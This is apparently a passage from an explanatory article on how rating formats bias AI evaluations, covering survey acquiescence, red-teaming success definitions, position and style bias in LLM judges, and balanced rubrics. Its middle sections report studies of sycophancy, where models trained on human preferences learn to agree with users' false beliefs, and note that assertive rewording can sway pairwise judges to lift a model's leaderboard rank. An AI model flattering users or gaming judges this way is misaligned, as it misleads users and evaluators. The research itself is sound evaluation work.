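Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. When failures are this rare, it matters a lot whether raters are asked if Sparrow followed the rule or if it broke the rule. Suppose 5% of raters say "yes" to anything. If the question was "Did Sparrow follow the rule?", the true violation rate would be 1 − (0.92 − 0.05)/0.95, or 8.4%, close to the reported figure. If the question was "Did Sparrow break the rule?", the true rate would be (0.08 − 0.05)/0.95, or 3.2%.

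A rater who has just tried to break a rule may want to have succeeded, which would push the violation rate up. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who scored their own attacks and reported success about 35% of the time, may have had the same bias. Ganguli and colleagues later had three other people rate 1,000 of the attacks. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when they counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks, so a few people's rating habits could have moved the average.

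Low agreement is unsurprising when graders share no definition of success. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

"Did the attack succeed?" can mean "Did the model do what the attacker asked?" or "Could the output cause harm?" In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which arguably earns a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. Using one set of automated ratings from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found that 4.6% of attacks succeeded if they counted ratings of 3 or more as success, and 1.3% if they counted only 5. A team that changes its question format and its cutoff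 at the same time won't know which change affected the result.

Careless grading can lower harm ratings instead of pushing them towards "yes". Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random answers would average around 50, so they could explain part of the gap if most of the prompts deserved high ratings. Careless graders can therefore make a safety team's results look better than they should, even if none of the graders are yea-sayers.

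A different problem with thumbs buttons is that most people press neither. A Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Reactions on Facebook are visible to others, so the imbalance may be smaller in a private chat. But even a moderate imbalance distorts the approval rate. Suppose 70% of 10,000 responses satisfy their users, satisfied users press thumbs-up 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 0.5% of the time. The developer receives 140 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, an apparent approval rate of 90%. Asking a random sample of users would avoid much of this problem, provided that most of them answer.

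### When labellers prefer agreeable responses

A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear may also collect more approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and how well the response matched the user's views. They then fitted the model

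P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped a response to win.

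The crowdworkers preferred responses that agreed with the user, and would still prefer them if the question were "Which response is worse?" This isn't acquiescence to the question format, because they chose between A and B and had no statement to agree with. A developer therefore can't remove the preference by rewording an agree/disagree question.

In a second experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers read a user's misconception, a response that explained the mistake and a response that persuasively agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The wrong response had probably convinced the labellers who chose it, because they had no internet access and the chatbot was not endorsing their own views.

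In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have since examined three datasets, including HH-RLHF. They used a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, and the percentage in which it agreed less. The rest were ties.

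| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 24.9 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 19.8 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that labellers reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, had a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, had almost no gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the labeller's role may partly explain the difference. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them doesn't isolate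 the effect of the labelling method.

Even a small preference for agreement can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result that an ideally trained model produces each response in proportion to

(original probability) × exp(β × reward),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Take the simple case where a response either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, and labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time. The usual reward model turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.55/0.45)^β. If the original model agreed half the time, it will agree 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10. If the original model almost never agreed with the false belief, there would be little to amplify. Unlike a general tendency to approve,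 a preference for agreeable responses does not cancel out in comparisons.

### An experiment on labellers

A fairly small study could measure acquiescence among labellers directly. It would need a set of AI answers that experts had already checked, half of them accurate and half not. Each labeller would judge 20 answers picked at random, and would see only one of three questions throughout:

- "This answer is accurate." Agree or disagree?
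- "This answer is inaccurate." Agree or disagree?
- Is this answer accurate or inaccurate?

The main outcome would be the share of answers that labellers judge accurate, counting "disagree" as approval in the second arm. In the simple model, acquiescence of 10% would raise approval from 50% to 55% in the first arm and lower it to 45% in the second. Leniency would raise approval in all three arms. Because experts had checked the answers, the study could also compare true positive and true negative rates. Acquiescence should reduce the true negative rate in the first arm and the true positive rate in the second.

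To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the first arm and the third, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

independent judgements per arm. But judgements by the same person are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, roughly what the simple model predicts when 10% of people agree with everything, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. That comes to about 230 labellers per arm, or 690 in total, fewer than Kern and colleagues recruited. A team with less money could drop the third question and look only for the 10-point gap between the opposite statements, which would take about 60 labellers per arm. It would then learn whether labellers acquiesce about as much as survey respondents, but not how much a neutral question would help.

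The labellers should work under their normal instructions and pay, ideally with some of them starting the test late in a shift. A few answers should appear twice, because people can be inconsistent. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If the researchers add trap questions, "yes" should be the wrong answer to half of them and "no" to the other half. Otherwise the screening would selectively remove the yea-sayers whom the researchers are trying to count.

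## Replacing agreement with a choice or a specific scale

A team that can't run such an experiment can still replace agree/disagree questions for labellers with an item-specific scale or a forced choice, though these two formats measure different things.

### Rewriting one question

Suppose a labelling form contains the statement "This answer is mostly accurate", with five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A labeller has to work out that the statement is about accuracy, then judge how accurate the answer is, for example "about half right". *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the format then adds two steps. Before picking an option, the labeller must compare "half right" with "mostly accurate" and decide whether the difference means they agree or disagree.

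"Disagree" is also ambiguous. A labeller may disagree that an answer is mostly right either because it is mostly wrong or because it is completely right. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer, 2005) gives the example of someone who rejects the statement "I like my wife" because he loves her.

The item-specific version is "How accurate is this answer?", with five options from "not at all" to "completely accurate". A labeller who thinks the answer is about half right can choose "moderately accurate" directly. To write this version, the developer must decide which quality the original statement is about, which isn't always obvious. Dykema and colleagues quote a survey statement that employers should do more to recruit and promote qualified women to make up for past discrimination. People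 could disagree with what it implies about the past, employers' duties or the remedy. A grading item like "The response is safe and helpful" also combines separate qualities, so it needs two scales. Some of the research Dykema and colleagues review supports using five options, all with verbal labels, ordered from low to high.

The forced-choice version is "Which response is more accurate, A or B?" It ranks the two responses but doesn't show whether either is good enough to show to users. If response A is "Sydney, in 1901" and response B is "Canberra, in 1901", B ranks higher despite the wrong year. With the scale, the developer can require a rating of at least "very accurate". But labellers may differ in what they mean by "very", and two responses that differ slightly in accuracy can get the same rating.

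In a forced choice between two verdicts on one response, such as "Is this answer accurate or inaccurate?", the labeller judges whether the response is good enough. But as with a yes/no question, the labeller has to decide how much error to accept.

### The case for item-specific scales

The most extensive evidence comes from Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, who ran four experiments in the European Social Survey. Respondents answered questions on the same topic twice, with about an hour of other questions in between. The researchers randomly varied the format of the second set, usually in groups of more than 500 people per country. From the correlations between the answers, they estimated the parts of a simple model:

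answer = h × T + random error,

T = v × opinion + m × format habit.

T is the stable part of a person's answer. A "format habit" is a consistent way of using one format whatever the question is about, which could include yea-saying. The researchers defined a question's quality as h²v², the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion. The table gives the quality of the three questions in each experiment, using the best agree/disagree version where there were several.

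| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors behave | 14 | 0.21, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.37 |
| Respondents' own jobs | 10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.58, 0.60 |
| Whom to admit as immigrants | 23 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 |

The third row is the fairest comparison because both figures come from the second set of questions. The same item-specific scale scored even higher, 0.85 to 0.89, when respondents first answered it. The second row compares item-specific scales with options from "not at all true" to "very true", which also require people to accept or reject a statement.

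Item-specific scales did better on 11 of the 12 questions. The exception was whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, which most respondents probably couldn't know. In Belgium, though, the true/false format did much better on the questions about jobs. Adding points to an agree/disagree scale did not help. On the effects of immigration, quality fell from about 0.45 with five points to between 0.21 and 0.32 with eleven.

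Differences of this size affect the correlations researchers find between sets of answers. If two measures both have a quality of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as 0.3, leaving aside any effect of a shared question format. If both have a quality of 0.76, it will appear as 0.46.

But higher quality doesn't mean a more accurate approval rate, because quality would stay the same if every labeller rated every response one point too high. Acquiescence lowers quality only because some people acquiesce more than others. Saris and colleagues also suggest that people interpret the agree/disagree scale differently, which could explain their results. Some use "strongly" to mean that what they are rating is extreme, and others to mean that they are certain. The experiments can't separate this explanation from acquiescence.

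### Experiments that found no advantage

*Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) compared item-specific and agree/disagree questions about political efficacy (how much influence people feel they have on politics) in the 2012 American National Election Study. The two formats were equally reliable and valid. The item-specific questions had no advantage in validity even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce.

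*Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller experiment in which interviewers asked 64 people eleven questions about trust, half of them in each format. Agree/disagree answers were more consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.85, against 0.60 for the other format). Average trust hardly differed, and neither format was clearly better at predicting who would take part in medical research. Yea-saying is unlikely to explain the higher consistency, because six of the questions were favourable to researchers and five unfavourable, so people who agreed with everything would have contradicted themselves.

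The interviews suggest some more practical reasons. Respondents heard the options instead of reading them, and the item-specific options changed from question to question, so some people forgot them. Those who didn't know what to think could answer "neither agree nor disagree" in the agree/disagree format, but the item-specific format had no such option, and 10% of its answers were missing, compared with 3%. Labellers who read the options on a screen won't have to remember them, but they may still need a "can't tell" option.

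In *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions* (Wessman, 2023), about 4,400 members of a Swedish online panel judged ten political proposals in one of three formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.53 with item-specific options and 0.15 lower with agree/disagree options, which looks like the opposite of acquiescence.

The scoring could explain much of this gap. The agree/disagree scale ran from "agree completely" to "do not agree at all", with three milder degrees of agreement in between. On the proposal to shrink the public sector, someone who wanted no change would score 0.5 on the item-specific scale, whose middle option was to neither increase nor decrease the sector, but probably 0 on the agree/disagree scale. Someone who wanted a small cut would score 0.75 on the item-specific scale and perhaps 0.25 on the agree/disagree scale, for "agree a little".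 The layout also differed, with the item-specific questions on separate screens and the agree/disagree questions in a grid.

Wessman also looked for people who agreed completely with both a proposal and its reverse, and found only nine cases across two pairs of questions, each answered by nearly 1,400 people. Extreme yea-saying was therefore rare in this panel, but the count leaves out anyone who agreed mildly with both.

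In their 2021 review, Dykema and colleagues found 20 experiments that compared the two formats. Not all of them measured the same outcomes.

| Outcome | Item-specific better | No consistent difference | Agree/disagree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Resistance to acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A tally like this gives a study of 64 people the same weight as one in 23 countries. Still, the results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A specific scale can produce higher-quality data, as in the European experiments, without changing the average answer, which is what Wessman measured. Most experiments also changed something besides the format, such as the order of the options or whether there was a neutral midpoint. Some surveys may also have little acquiescence to remove. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion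 Validity* (2026) reports that the size of the bias varies across samples and attitudes.

Another possibility is that people acquiesce mainly when they have no real view. Saris and colleagues noted in 2005 that such people might answer at random in a different format, which would be no more informative. The poor result for the question about doctors keeping the truth from patients fits this idea. A labeller who has no idea when parliament first met in Canberra won't become more accurate with a better scale, although their guesses may stop leaning towards approval.

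On balance, an item-specific scale is the better default for questions of degree because it is simpler to answer and the largest experiments favour it. But these studies don't show that switching to one will lower an inflated approval rate, let alone by how much.

### Why a comparison removes the lean towards "yes"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates a grader's ability to tell good from bad from their readiness to say "yes". Suppose that each output gives the grader a numerical impression of its quality. These impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for bad outputs and d′ for good ones. d′ is the grader's sensitivity. The grader says "yes" if the impression exceeds some threshold. The criterion, c, is this threshold minus the midpoint between the two means, so a negative c means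 the grader leans towards "yes".

Evaluators can calculate both from the true positive rate (TPR) and the share of bad outputs that the grader approves, which is one minus the true negative rate (TNR):

d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR),

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve. The invented judge in the first section approved 95% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones. Its sensitivity is 1.645 − 0.674, or 0.97, and its criterion is −½ (1.645 + 0.674), or −1.16. A judge with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0 would approve 69% of good outputs and 31% of bad ones.

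Now give each judge one good output and one bad one and ask which is better. The judge compares its two impressions and picks the higher, so the threshold plays no part. The difference between the impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance of picking the good output is therefore

Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.69) ≈ 75%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both judges score 75%, although one approves far more bad outputs than the other when it grades them singly. With "Is this answer accurate or inaccurate?", by contrast, the threshold still matters, so a lenient judge would stay lenient.

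This assumes that a grader forms the same impressions of two outputs side by side as it does of each alone, and that it forms impressions at all. In the simple model from the survey experiments, yea-sayers don't, so in a comparison they would have to guess or always pick the same side. Their answers could no longer raise the approval rate, but would still be useless.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and criterion. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 6 or more as a vote to accept. In another, it compared pairs of papers, and they turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

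| | Single ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring an acceptable paper above an unacceptable one | 68% | 67% |
| Share of papers below the human cutoff that the method rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |

The two methods were about equally sensitive, but 97% of the single ratings fell between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed. Huang and Zhou rescaled the Elo ratings from the comparisons so that the worst paper got 1 and the best got 10. This put some papers below 6, and would have done so even if all of them had been excellent, so the comparisons did not supply a better cutoff by themselves.

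They then applied both methods to all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's cutoff to reject 59.5% of papers, the true share. Kappa, which measures agreement with the human verdicts, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for single ratings and was 0.079 for comparisons. Single ratings also needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. So a developer who knows roughly what share of outputs are bad may gain more by moving the cutoff than by switching to comparisons. Kappa was still close to 0 for both methods, so neither was much use for deciding about individual papers.

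### Position effects between two responses

A comparison can introduce a lean of its own, towards whichever response comes first or second. In the model above, the judge picks the first response if

(impression of first) − (impression of second) + b > 0,

where b is positive for a judge that favours the first position and negative for one that favours the second.

*Reliability without Validity* measured position bias in 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. Each judge compared pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences, in both orders. Without position bias, each position should win half the time. The difference from half was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The tests ran with the models' built-in reasoning turned off, so judges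 that reason first may behave differently.

A judge can have only a small overall lean toward one position and still change many of its verdicts when the responses are swapped. Suppose there are no ties, and the judge picks whichever response comes first in a share f of pairs and whichever comes second in a share s. Across both orders, the first position wins 50% + (f − s)/2 of the time, but f + s of the verdicts flip after a swap. If f and s are both 10%, the judge shows no overall lean, but 20% of its verdicts depend on the order. Evaluators should report the flip rate as well as the overall lean.

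The 16 judges tested for flipping had a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose questions have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The model that includes b predicts this increase, because b decides the verdict when two responses look equally good to the judge, which presumably happens more often when the questions are too hard for the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges, flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

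*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that more accurate judges flipped less, with a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges. But newer versions of a judge do not always flip less. Flip rates for four successive MiniMax releases ranged from 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest, M2.7, had the highest.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise records a tie. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either a tie or human review when the two results differ.

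Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. The new model wins 50 comparisons and loses 30 regardless of order, and the other 20 go to whichever response comes first. The new model appears to win 70% of the time if its response always comes first, and 50% if it always comes second. Running both orders and counting each of those 20 comparisons as half a win gives 60%.

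Showing each pair once in a random order would give about the same average with half as many judgments. But the verdicts on those 20 pairs would still depend on the order, which matters if the developer wants to train on them. Running both orders identifies these pairs, although it doesn't show which response is better.

### Which format is easier to sway

Running both orders does not control for style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama and two Qwen open-weight models as judges, using pairwise comparisons and single scores from 1 to 7. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing response in a different style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors, and asked the judge again. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the preference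 flipped, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the losing response | Pairwise | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2 | 9.3 |
| More polite and flattering | 34.9 | 9.7 |

The pairwise prompts already used both orders, so position effects do not explain the difference. Some flips may have been correct, because rewriting may have improved some of these open-ended answers.

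A second test dealt with that problem by using formatting rules that a program could check. If two responses followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring each one separately. In pairwise comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Comparisons are easier to sway than ratings, possibly because a confident tone slightly improves the judge's impression of a response, which can be enough to decide the winner between two equally good ones. On a seven-point scale, the same slight improvement often leaves the score unchanged.

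When one response broke one or more of the three rules, the two larger judges still reliably gave the better response a higher single score, whether or not the faulty one sounded assertive. This suggests that single scores are not robust merely because they are coarse. The same judges' pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the faulty response was assertive, especially if it broke only one or two of the rules. A developer could exploit this weakness to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of three low-ranked models more assertive, and the models rose much further under pairwise grading than under single scores.

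These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway, at least by length. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between a response's length and its chance of winning in any of its 21 judges. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded responses with harmless text and measured a verbosity bias of about 13% in the MiniMax judges, compared with 55% in the small Qwen3-1.7B. The padding test is more direct because it lengthens a response without changing the rest of its content.

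Some evidence also favours comparisons. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise verdicts matched human preferences better than single scores did. That is a good reason to use comparisons to predict preferences, but it doesn't show that the verdicts reflect accuracy, because an assertive style can sway people too. Huang and Zhou found no clear difference in how well the two formats ranked papers, and they did not test changes of style.

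Pairwise verdicts don't always produce a consistent ranking, either. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases.

*FairJudge* (2026) tries to remove conflicts between single scores and pairwise verdicts by training a judge on both formats and rewarding it when the two agree. The judge could still be wrong when they agree, since it could learn to favour assertive responses in both formats.

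A developer who needs both a ranking and a minimum standard could score each response on its own and use comparisons only to break ties. Another option is to compare each response with a reference answer that experts consider barely acceptable. A response that wins is good enough, though the standard depends on which reference the experts chose.

| Purpose | Suitable format | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
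| Choose between two models or prompts | Forced choice between responses, in both orders | An assertive or flattering style wins; both responses may be bad |
| Decide whether a response is good enough | Item-specific scale, with a cutoff checked against expert grades | Scores bunch above the cutoff; graders interpret the labels differently |
| Check one rule or fact | Choice between two named verdicts, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate" | Lenient graders approve bad outputs; graders who don't know have to guess |
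| Rank many responses | Single scores, then comparisons between those that tie | Pairwise verdicts may contradict one another |

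## Balancing positive and negative wordings

A team that has to keep a yes/no question, for instance to compare new results with old ones, can balance the wording by asking half of the graders "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Is this response unhelpful?" It can also mix favourable and unfavourable items on the same form. If there are five of each and each answer that favours the response earns a point, a grader who says "yes" to everything gives the response five points out of ten.

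### How much reversing a question changes the answers

The political scientists Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts tried the first method in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. They asked 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly showed each respondent either the original wording, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or a reversed version, such as "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". They counted answering "false" to the reversed version as believing in the endorsement, and answering "not sure" to either version as not believing in it.

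If nobody acquiesced, the two versions should give about the same figure. But for 52 of the 53 questions, the original wording produced more apparent belief. The table shows some of the differences.

| Claim | Original wording (%) | Reversed wording, recoded (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| Presidential candidates should accept narrow defeats | 80 | 52 | 28 |
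| Trump refused to say in a 2016 debate whether he would concede | 53 | 32 | 21 |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Among the rumours, the largest gap was 43 points, for Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Gaps were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the rumours were about American politics and the respondents had never heard of them. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem. Only one question, about the 9/11 attacks, had a gap in the other direction, of 12.5 points, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they had reversed it badly.

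Careless respondents probably account for some of these gaps, since some of the surveys recruited people through Lucid, where such respondents are common.

Acquiescence was more common among people who were very conservative, very liberal, younger, less educated or worse with numbers. People also acquiesced more when a claim suited their politics, which made political divisions look larger than they were. On a belief scale from 0 to 1 for a set of widely reported fake headlines, people whose ideology matched the headline scored 0.150 higher with the original wording but only 0.083 higher with the reversed wording.

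Hill and Roberts cite an early example of this kind of mistake from *The American Voter* (1960), which showed that less educated people had seemed more authoritarian in earlier research only because they agreed with more statements. Yet reversed questions remain rare. Of 28 studies Hill and Roberts reviewed that asked about a false or conspiratorial claim, 27 used agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false questions, and none randomly reversed the same question.

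### Correcting an approval rate

Hill and Roberts use the two wordings to estimate what people would have answered without acquiescence. Let b be the true approval rate and a the amount by which acquiescence shifts it. Once the answers to the reversed question are recoded as approval or disapproval,

original = b + a,

reversed = b − a.

Adding the two lines removes a, and subtracting them removes b, so

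b = (original + reversed) / 2,

a = (original − reversed) / 2.

Suppose 70% of one group of graders say a chatbot's responses are helpful, and 45% of another group say they are unhelpful. If nobody answered "unsure", the remaining 55% of the second group approve. The estimated approval rate is (70 + 55)/2, or 62.5%, and the estimated bias is (70 − 55)/2, or 7.5 points.

With 500 independent answers to each wording, both estimates have a margin of error of about 3 points. A single wording with 1,000 answers would have the same margin, so splitting the sample loses almost no precision. The two wordings must count equally, though. If 800 graders saw the first question and 200 saw the second, pooling all their answers would give 67%, while averaging the two percentages would still give 62.5%.

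The method also works for comparing groups. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers would both approve of 60% of responses, but that acquiescence shifts the experts' answers by 2 points and the crowdworkers' by 10. The original question gives 62% and 70%, which looks like a real difference of opinion. The reversed question gives 58% and 50%. Averaging within each group gives 60% for both. Hill and Roberts do the same with a regression,

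answer = β₀ + β₁x + β₂D + β₃Dx + error,

where x describes the respondent and D is +1 for the original wording and −1 for the reversed one. β₁ estimates the difference in views, and β₃ the difference in acquiescence.

### When the two wordings are not equally biased

The correction assumes that acquiescence shifts agreement with both wordings by the same amount. If the shifts are a₁ for the original and a₂ for the reversed wording, the average is off by (a₁ − a₂)/2. Hill and Roberts stress that they have not tested the assumption of equal shifts, and recommend reporting the result for each wording as well as the average.

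The assumption fails even in the simple model from the survey experiments, where a share c of graders agree with any statement. These graders raise the approval rate by c(1 − b) with the original wording and lower it by cb with the reversed wording, so the two shifts are the same size only if b is 50%. The table shows the results if c is 15%.

| True approval (%) | Original wording (%) | Reversed wording, recoded (%) | Average (%) |
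|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| 65 | 70.3 | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| 90 | 91.5 | 76.5 | 84.0 |

When the true rate is 90%, the average is 6 points too low, while the original question alone is 1.5 points too high. In this model, the original question is more accurate than the average whenever more than 75% of responses are good, which is true of many chatbots. Dividing the reversed result by 1 − c, where c is the gap between the wordings, gives the true rate under this model. For the earlier example, this gives 55/0.85, or 64.7%, while the average gives 62.5%.

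An evaluator cannot tell from two percentages which of these models is right. But if acquiescence is the only bias and always pushes answers towards "yes", the true rate lies between the two results, however large each shift is. A cautious evaluator would therefore report the range, 55% to 70% in the example, along with their preferred estimate.

If the two wordings differ in tone, even the range can miss the true rate. Suppose the true approval rate is 65% and acquiescence adds 5 points to the "yes" answers in both groups, but 10% of graders think a response is unhelpful and find the word "unhelpful" too harsh to use. Then 70% say "helpful" and 35 + 5 − 10, or 30%, say "unhelpful". After recoding, both wordings give 70%, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that there is no acquiescence and that the approval rate is 70%. Roper ran into the same problem with "forbid" and "allow".

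### The costs of reversing a question

The surest way to reverse a statement is to add "not", but a hurried grader may overlook it. Suppose that nobody acquiesces, the true approval rate is b, and a share m of graders miss the "not" and so give the opposite of the answer they intended. The reversed wording then gives

b(1 − m) + (1 − b)m.

If 90% of people hold a view and 10% misread the reversed question, the reversed wording gives a figure of 82%. The 8-point gap would look like acquiescence, and averaging the two wordings would lower a correct figure of 90% to 86%. When few people hold a view, misreading instead raises the reversed figure towards 50%, so it can't explain the gap on the question about violence and vote counting.

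A word like "unhelpful" is harder to overlook than "not helpful", but it isn't an exact opposite of "helpful". A grader may think a mediocre response is neither helpful nor unhelpful and say "no" to both questions. This raises the approval rate under the reversed wording relative to the original, which hides acquiescence.

Hill and Roberts checked whether imperfect opposites could explain their results. For 35 questions, they could make an unambiguous opposite by adding or removing "not" and adjusting the verb. The average bias was slightly larger for these questions (8.9 points) than for the rest (7.3), so imperfect opposites were not the main cause of the bias.

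Balancing also corrects only the average, not the individual answers. In the simple model with c at 15% and a true approval rate of 90%, the original question mislabels 1.5% of responses and the reversed question 13.5%. A balanced set of labels therefore contains 7.5% errors, five times as many as the original question alone would have produced. This makes balancing a poor choice if a developer wants to train a model on the labels. Two equally good responses could also get different labels just because their graders saw different questions. Collecting answers to both wordings for every response, from different graders, would at least show which labels need another look.

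A choice between two named verdicts is probably better for individual labels. The American National Election Studies similarly ask which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, and then how confident the respondent is. Hill and Roberts expect this format to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats, although the confidence question may still need correcting. They found no evidence that a multiple-choice format they tried was better.

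### Positive and negative criteria for LLM judges

Rubrics for LLM judges often already contain both positive and negative items. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations published by OpenAI, physicians wrote criteria with positive points for desirable content and negative points for errors and risks. The judge decides only whether a response meets each criterion, and meeting a negative one lowers the response's score. A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" will therefore get the negative criteria backwards.

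The rubric for the Canberra question gives +6 for the right city, +4 for the right year and −5 for padding. "Canberra, in 1901" gets only the city right, so it should score 0.6, and the same answer with three irrelevant paragraphs should score 0.1. A judge that marks the padding criterion "met" when there is no padding and "not met" when there is would swap the two scores.

*RubricHub* (2026) uses a grader prompt in the style of HealthBench, with an explanation and two examples meant to prevent this. The prompt instructs the judge to decide whether a criterion is met, not whether the response is good. In the first example, a chatbot correctly warns a user about smoking, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The right verdict is "false", because the chatbot did not fail. This takes some thought even for a person, since approving the response means saying "no"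 to "fails". In the second example, a concise response does not meet the criterion "Is overly verbose". *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples in its prompt for grading answers to Chinese legal questions.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework whose prompt labels each criterion as positive or negative. For both, the judge decides whether the thing described is present. A response that mentions a dangerous practice only to warn against it does not meet a negative criterion. The framework sends each criterion to the judge separately, and the prompt tells the judge to ignore the response's overall quality. The labels may prevent confusion, but they also show the judge which verdict would favour the response.

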